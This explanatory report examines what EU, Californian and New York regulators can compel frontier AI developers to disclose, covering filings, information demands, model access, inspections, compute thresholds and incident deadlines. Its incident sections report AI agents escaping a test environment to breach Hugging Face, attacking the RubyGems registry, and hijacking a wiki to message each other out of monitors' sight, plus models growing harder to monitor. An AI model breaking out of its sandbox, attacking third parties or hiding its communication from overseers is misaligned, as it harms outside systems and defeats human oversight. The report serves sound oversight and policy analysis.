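# What AI regulators can see inside frontier developers: information powers under current law

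## Who regulates frontier developers, and what an information power consists of

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require these companies to manage the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The companies hold most of the information an official would need to judge whether they are doing this. Their researchers know what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards. Their managers know which teams already use the model, and for what, months before the public hears of it. Employees are also usually the ones who see a test go wrong.

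An information power is a public body's legal right to obtain documents, answers, access or testimony from a company, with a penalty for refusal. A regulator without one depends on what the company chooses to publish or show. California's legislature gave this as a reason for acting in the findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI (full text in the AGORA legal archive). It found that the major developers already routinely published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so the state needed mandatory reporting. New York's legislature included nearly the same finding in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

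### The public bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. These models can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. A model's provider is whoever develops it and places it on the market under its own name. The office began enforcing the Act's rules for these providers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

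In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the confidential filings that SB 53 requires, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

New York gives the task to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the office has no filings to read.

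The US government's model-testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) linked the change to the Trump administration's emphasis on innovation. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The centre's task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

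The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests models with the developers' agreement. It and CAISI's predecessor have jointly tested a model before its release.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the American economy. Congress wrote its investigative powers long before frontier models existed, and they apply to AI companies much as they do to other businesses.

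The AI Office, the two states and the FTC can thus compel at least some disclosure. CAISSI and AISI rely on consent.

### Compelled and voluntary disclosure

Developers let CAISI and AISI test their models under voluntary access agreements, and can withdraw that access without breaking the law. A company that ignores a binding demand commits an offence or an infringement, even if it disagrees with the regulator's reasons.

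The EU added Article 75a to the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The article governs the AI Office's supervision of certain AI products and lets the office ask for information by "simple request" or by decision. With a simple request, the office must tell the company that it has no duty to reply but that a voluntary reply must be correct. It must also mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers, so replying voluntarily carries some legal risk. With a decision, the company has to reply. The office must then also warn of fines for incomplete answers and point out that the company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

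Several rules are neither fully voluntary nor fully compulsory. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and has wide latitude over the content. Once it has published the framework, it can face a civil penalty for not following it. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. However, Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises signatories greater trust and tells non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

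A regulator may not use its formal powers first. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and expects to use formal powers if dialogue does not settle its concerns. This is often sensible, since engineers explain more in a conversation than lawyers do in a letter. Dialogue works best when both sides know that a binding demand can follow.

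### Four channels

A regulator gets information in four main ways, and a company can shape what the regulator learns much more in some than in others.

Filing is the most routine way for a regulator to get information. The developer must send a document by a set date or after a specified event, without being asked. California's large developers send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of risk from using their models inside the company, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. EU providers must also file when they reach a legal threshold and after serious incidents. The developer drafts the document in every case, so the regulator sees the facts as the company presents them.

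The power to demand documents and answers lets a regulator choose what to ask. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation a provider must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. However, officials can ask a precise question only if they already suspect there is something to find.

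Technical access means that the regulator, or an expert working for it, examines the model itself. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an API (the interface by which software sends queries to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this may include the model's weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Access may extend to every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try.

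Entry to premises is the most intrusive information power. Article 75a lets AI Office officials enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and files during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police where appropriate. The article applies only to the AI systems that Article 75 assigns to the office, chiefly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. It does not give the office a right to inspect a developer because of the model alone.

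The table shows which body can use which channel.

| Body | Filings | Demands for documents and answers | Technical access | Entry to premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | For certain AI systems, within the EU |
| California (Cal OES, Attorney General) | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in SB 53 | None in SB 53 |
| New York's new office, from January 2027 | Yes, and it may add more by rule | None in the RAISE Act | None in the RAISE Act | None in the RAISE Act |
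| CAISSI | No | No | By agreement | No |
| AISI | No | No | By agreement | No |
| FTC | No routine AI filing | Yes, under general law | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |

### Seven questions to ask of any power

Two powers with the same name can differ widely in the information they give a regulator. An official can use these questions to assess how useful a given power is.

1. Which firms does it cover? The California and New York statutes apply to developers above a set amount of computing power and place their heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Geography matters as well: the AI Office's right of entry ends at the EU's borders, while most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States.

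2. What does it show? Cal OES receives a summary of a risk assessment, which is some way from the assessment and further still from the test results behind it. Direct access to the model lets the regulator produce results of its own.

3. At what point in a model's life does it apply? A model may spend months in training and internal use before release, if the company releases it at all. California's public transparency report falls due only when a developer makes a model available to others, whereas the confidential summaries to Cal OES concern internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so how early the AI Office may look is open to dispute. Age counts too. Wilson Sonsini points out that providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August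 2027 to comply.

4. Who can start it? With an incident report, the developer does, because it decides in the first instance whether an event meets the legal definition. The Commission starts a demand under Article 91, though its scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt one with a substantiated request. Before testing a model the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. Insiders can set things moving as well: the office runs a whistleblower tool, and SB 53 protects certain employees who take concerns to the Attorney General.

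5. What does refusal cost? Under Article 101 of the AI Act the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the ceiling is the same for refusing a request as for breaking the underlying rules. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states' main penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, even though smaller ones must report incidents too. For inspections, *Article 75c* lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments, which keep adding up until the company submits.

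6. Who checks the answer? In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing against making SB 53 the national rule, but the text of the statute bears it out. Cal OES must review incident reports, and the Act forbids materially false statements, yet it creates no right to test a model or inspect a company in order to find one. The AI Office can check a provider's answers by evaluating the model, if it has the people. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

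7. Whom may the regulator tell? California exempts incident reports from its public-records law but lets officials pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York's office may share its reports with other governmental bodies at its discretion. The AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. These limits protect trade secrets and security, and they also mean that one agency can hold a fact that another agency needs.

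### Training compute as a legal threshold

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models deserve the closest attention. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model, with extra duties for its provider, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

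One step in the exponent looks small on paper. One of the Commission's own examples, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, gives a sense of the gap. A small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which came to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Each chip therefore performed about 1.76 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. Dividing each threshold by that rate gives the following:

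| | 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 10²⁶ operations (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 5.7 million | 57 million |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 24 days | 237 days |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 2.4 days | 24 days |

If a company's largest model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but the company is not a frontier developer under California or New York law.

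The thresholds also differ in legal effect. A provider can contest the EU's presumption by showing that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing one on other grounds (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The state thresholds are definitions, which a developer cannot contest in this way. They can still go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that the first model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025 and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

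SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria because developers plan their chips and training time in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations when Google's video model Veo 2 was still recent. It used published details where companies gave them and inferred the rest, partly from benchmark scores.

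The EU therefore relies on providers to estimate their own training compute. A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it made its estimate, which may be off by up to 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That tolerance matters for training runs close to either the European or the American threshold, though it is small compared with the tenfold gap between them. A provider could in good faith estimate a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 0.84 × 10²⁵, and the AI Office would then receive no notification.

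## What EU providers must file without being asked

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must send the AI Office two kinds of document without being asked: a notice that the model meets the threshold, and a report when the model causes a serious incident. The provider must also write much more documentation and keep it ready in case the office requests it. Companies that signed the safety part of the Code of Practice have promised to send much of that material unprompted, so what the office knows about a developer depends heavily on whether the developer signed.

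### Notification and technical documentation

Article 52 requires a provider to file the notice within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. A company preparing a run well above 10²⁵ operations may therefore have to file before training has finished. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and the provider may also use the notice to contest the presumption of systemic risk. An official who reads it learns that a very large model exists or is coming, but almost nothing about what the model can do.

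Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, and Annex XI lists its contents. The documentation must describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training process and data, the computation used and the energy consumed. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also describe their evaluation strategies and results, their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and how the software components fit together.

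Providers do not send any of this to the AI Office by default, but they must have it ready and hand it over on request. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories complete the documentation before they place the model on the EU market and keep it for at least ten years. A provider that receives a request therefore cannot plausibly say that it needs months to write the answer.

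Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Some have not, and Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission had pressed them for more transparency.

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it and its infrastructure against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Only incident reporting requires a filing, so a provider could run poor evaluations for a year without having to send the AI Office any results.

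### The Code's safety framework and Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills much of this gap. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to two documents that the Act does not mention.

The safety framework describes the company's general method, including when during development it will run extra tests, what levels of risk it will accept, and what safeguards it would need at each level. It also estimates when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far, which gives officials some warning. The company must have its framework in place within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets unredacted access within five business days.

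In the Model Report, which covers a single model, the provider explains why it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable and lists the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. It gives the results of the relevant evaluations and describes its safeguards and their known limitations. It outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so. It attaches reports by outside evaluators where confidentiality allows, or explains why it used none.

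The provider must also include anything that materially changes the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include a new way to improve capabilities and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, so the companies' Model Reports had evidently not resolved the issue.

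The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, which leaves officials no time to study it before release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its justification and any changes to the risk landscape. If a signatory notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 and releases its model on Monday 2 August, the AI Office would have the framework by about 7 June. The full Model Report could arrive as late as 23 August, three weeks after release.

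Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a change in how people use the model. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

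A signatory may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. This exception matters most for American developers, since some of their tests for nuclear or cyber risks could involve classified information. Signatories may not redact trade secrets, because the Act obliges the AI Office to keep them confidential. They need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

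### Signatories and non-signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has promised Model Reports but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and in May 2026 Christoph still described it as the most prominent non-signatory.

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties as a signatory. It may show compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but under its guidelines the Commission expects the provider to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's. Meta, a non-signatory, must therefore still notify the Commission of any model above the threshold and report serious incidents. It does not have to send anything like a Model Report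 on release day, so officials who want the equivalent must request it. According to Christoph, the Commission will expect more detail from non-signatories in response to such requests.

The volume of filings could become a problem. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Each of those models would require a notice, and many would require a Model Report with regular updates. The experts considered the office that would receive these filings understaffed.

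### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from the statute. It does not give a number of days. The Code does. The deadlines that Samwald and colleagues set for the initial report vary with the harm, and start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

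| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying-out of model weights, even by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

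The deadlines also apply when the company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, but the analysis of root causes can come later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

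A company can say in its initial report that it does not yet know something, so an unfinished investigation is no excuse for filing late, although companies treat it as one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare system's statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its inquiry.

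Deciding which events count is harder. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition leaves key terms vague, refers to an AI system although Article 55 concerns models, and does not mention cyberattacks. The Commission wrote its September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents for Article 73, the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025).

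Lawyers disagree about whether one prominent incident was reportable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, and that the Commission's guidance treating cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents is not binding.

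OpenAI reported the incident anyway. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so a company can report an incident without giving the regulator all the information it needs.

### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is the public registry from which programmers download software packages for the Ruby language. In May 2026 its operator, Ruby Central, stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). Four months later, outside researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents (Kovacs, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, 2026).

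On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI said publicly that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

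Whether the Act required the missing report, as Soares says it did, depends on how officials classify the event. OpenAI had acknowledged its agents' involvement by 12 September. If the event was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline would have passed by 17 September, the day before Euractiv published. If it was serious harm to property, OpenAI had until 27 September. If it was neither, there was no deadline. Both deadlines would be earlier if OpenAI knew of its agents' role before the researchers published.

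The record is less clear for another incident that spring, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. On 7 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he would not say when. TNW understood this to be a report on the wiki, according to its article *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Eleven days after Regnier's statement, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier and Euractiv can both be right only if he was referring to a report on something else, such as the Hugging Face incident.

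Outsiders cannot settle this because the AI Office does not publish the reports. According to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that its models acted in ways it had not intended, and the Hugging Face episode as a security incident. How a company classifies an incident internally can thus influence whether it files.

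### What silence means

If no report arrives, officials cannot tell why from that alone. There may have been no incident. The company may have judged the event too minor to report, or may still be investigating. It may also have noticed nothing. TNW reports, for example, that outside researchers found the wiki takeover after existing monitoring had missed it. The company's lawyers may also believe that the duty does not cover unreleased models, though this is disputed.

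A rough calculation shows how much officials can infer when a developer reports no incidents. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the developer had a serious incident in the past three months. If the developer always reported incidents, the absence of a report would lower that probability to zero. Euractiv discussed three OpenAI incidents, of which the company reported one or two, depending on which account of the wiki is correct. If developers report one in three incidents, the absence of a report lowers the probability only to 40%. If they report two in three, it falls to 25%.

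Three incidents are far too few to estimate a reporting rate, and some may not have met the legal definition. The sample also leaves out any incidents that never became public, which would make the true rate lower.

When a company has not reported an incident, officials can learn more by checking its other documents. The Code uses a wider category, near misses, for the company's own risk management. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that near misses appear nowhere in the Act, but that under the Code they can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework or update its Model Report. A company that decides an event was not serious may therefore still have to revise its Model Report and explain the change in the changelog. If the press reports an incident and the next changelog does not mention it, officials can ask the company why.

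The Code also makes it harder for signatories to claim they did not know about an incident, because they have promised to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and research papers. OpenAI would almost certainly have seen the RubyGems findings once the researchers published them. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report a borderline case.

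*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends going further by making near misses reportable, covering incidents during training and internal use, specifying which data developers must preserve, and piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would let regulators infer more from the absence of a report, because companies would have fewer grounds for deciding that an event does not count. They would also give a small office many more reports to read, most of them about events that harmed nobody.

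### What the filings leave out

Even a complete set of filings contains only a small part of the evidence behind a company's safety claims. The Model Report includes evaluation results, but the Code requires only five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any that materially affect the company's understanding of a risk. Five samples will rarely reveal an uncommon behaviour. If a model tries to deceive its testers in 1% of runs, there is only about a 5% chance that the random samples include one of those runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it has little reason to if the first five show nothing wrong.

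The filings also contain little about how the company reached its decisions. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the law does not compel them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is a fair description of the Act, though signatories of the Code must keep track of their key decisions and give the AI Office that information on request. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what a provider should choose.

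Internal dissent is even harder to find in these filings. The Code lists anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but it does not require companies to submit them. A signatory must also assess at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them. The Code requires it to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but not this assessment. A company could therefore record an engineer's objection to a release without including it in any filing.

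The filings also contain nothing that would let officials check them independently. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) told EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results.

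If a provider does not notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, the Commission can designate the model itself, but only after finding out that it exists. Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a released model, but an unreleased model leaves far fewer traces. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

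## Demanding documents and answers under EU law

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request information that a company's filings leave out. If a Model Report contains only five sample transcripts from an evaluation, for example, officials may want to see the full set, or the record of how the company decided to release the model. The AI Office handles these requests on the Commission's behalf. Article 91 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that did not sign the Code of Practice.

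### How a request works

The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. Article 91 does not say who should attend or how long it should last. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Talking first lets officials find out which records exist and what the company calls them. Otherwise, a company might answer that it has no "red-teaming reports" because its staff file them under another name.

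Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a European Commission request for documents or information must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no standard number of days for a reply. Under the Commission's July 2026 implementing regulation, officials setting a deadline must consider both the company's right to be heard and the need to move the case along. They can extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons before it expires, but must first consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. The company must reply electronically, and a file that the Commission cannot open counts as not received.

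Anything the Commission requests beyond the provider's required documentation must be necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Officials do not need to suspect a breach, but they must tie each request to a duty. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, so officials could easily justify asking for the results of every run of a biological-weapons test. They would find it much harder to justify asking for a year of the research team's messages. Emails in which an engineer objected to a release fall somewhere in between. The emails could show that the company knew of a risk it had a duty to reduce, though its lawyers might reply that the duty covers the company's actions, not its staff's opinions. The Act does not define which requests count as necessary. Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets.

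The provider or its representative must answer, through the people who legally represent the company. Lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Because the Commission cannot choose who answers, lawyers may change an engineer's account of a failed test before the Commission receives it. Article 91 also mentions only the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to question a cloud company that hosts the model, an outside evaluator or a former employee.

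The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, which include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. The panel can therefore ask about a new danger before anyone suspects a specific breach. The Commission decides whether to send the request.

### Fines for missing and false answers

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

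A model provider that fails to comply with an Article 91 request or misleads the Commission risks the full 3%. The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets a single maximum, and the conduct it lists includes failing to comply with such a request. Christoph instead puts the maximum for failing to comply at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would be €300 million for the company discussed above. That lower figure comes from Article 99(5), which, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, covers false information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that assess high-risk AI systems.

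The fine could be far lower. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments the provider made under the Code. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 gives the Commission the power to fine providers. It also refers to periodic penalty payments, but only where it explains how the Commission should fix an amount. If a provider replies three months late, the Commission can count the delay when it sets the fine, but has no clear basis for charging by the day.

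### The five-year limit

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, from the day it stops. Under the implementing regulation, a request for information restarts the five years, as does a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time during which a Commission decision is before the Court.

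Suppose a provider stops breaking a rule on 1 March 2027. If the Commission does nothing, its power to fine lapses in March 2032. If it sends a request about the matter in June 2030, it has until June 2035. A second request in June 2034 would restart the five years, but the ten-year limit would end the period in March 2037.

A short letter or an invitation to talk can thus keep a case from expiring while officials work on something else, so a provider cannot use up the time limit by spending years in friendly discussions.

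### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's enforcement powers had taken effect three weeks earlier. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

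A company may decline a "simple request" under Article 75a. Under Article 91, which makes no such distinction, the provider "shall supply" the information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies have a legal duty to respond, and that if one does not, the Commission can send a second request before it turns to fines. Article 101 does not require the second request.

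The requests covered safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. She said it had also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The copyright questions, about how developers comply with EU copyright rules, went to those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries about copyright.

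Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia across all the requests. The Commission confirmed that total on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv gives the figure for the copyright questions. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The accounts are consistent if most recipients had to answer questions about copyright and documentation, and a smaller group also had to answer questions about security. The figure is therefore poor evidence that officials questioned 30 companies about dangerous models.

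The Commission did not name the recipients or say whether OpenAI or Anthropic were among them. It may have left out some of the most important developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with several of them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office.

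Christoph had suggested in May that the office could start by asking every signatory of the Code to show how it was meeting its commitments. That would have given officials comparable written answers from most of the leading developers. The August round helped the office reach companies that had kept quiet, but it still relied on conversation with some of the others. That changed in October, when the office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests about incidents during testing (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

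The Commission has not said how many companies answered the August requests or whether it found the answers adequate, and it has announced no fines. The Star describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In the open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November, three policy organisations urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market.

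Officials can at least compare each reply with what they already hold. If a company's reply describes weekly checks for misuse and its Model Report describes monthly ones, the office can ask about the discrepancy. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to keep their documentation complete, up to date and internally consistent.

### Interviews and entry to premises

The articles on general-purpose models do not support an Associated Press report that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Article 91 covers documents and information that the company supplies. Article 92, in the European Commission's text, covers access to the model itself. It also allows a structured dialogue about internal testing and safeguards. Engineers might well take part in that dialogue, but Article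 101 does not list declining to take part among the grounds for a fine. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials question an employee of their choice or enter an office.

The Act does provide these powers for the AI systems that Article 75 assigns to the office. Article 75a, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including inspection powers from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. McNeil's statement is therefore right about an inspection of ChatGPT, but wrong if it refers to supervision of ChatGPT's underlying model.

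The two sets of powers differ in other ways too:

| | General-purpose models (Articles 91, 92 and 101) | AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Yes | Yes |
| Questions to staff | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Order to keep documents | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for ignoring a binding demand | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
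| Maximum fine for a false answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily payments until the company complies | No clear power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The company with a turnover of €30 billion could have to pay up to about €4.1 million a day. The lower maximum that Christoph gives for models does apply to false answers about systems.

The order to keep documents could matter a great deal. If a model provider routinely deletes its test transcripts, they may be gone before an Article 91 request arrives. For a system, the office can order the company to keep whatever the office needs to assess compliance.

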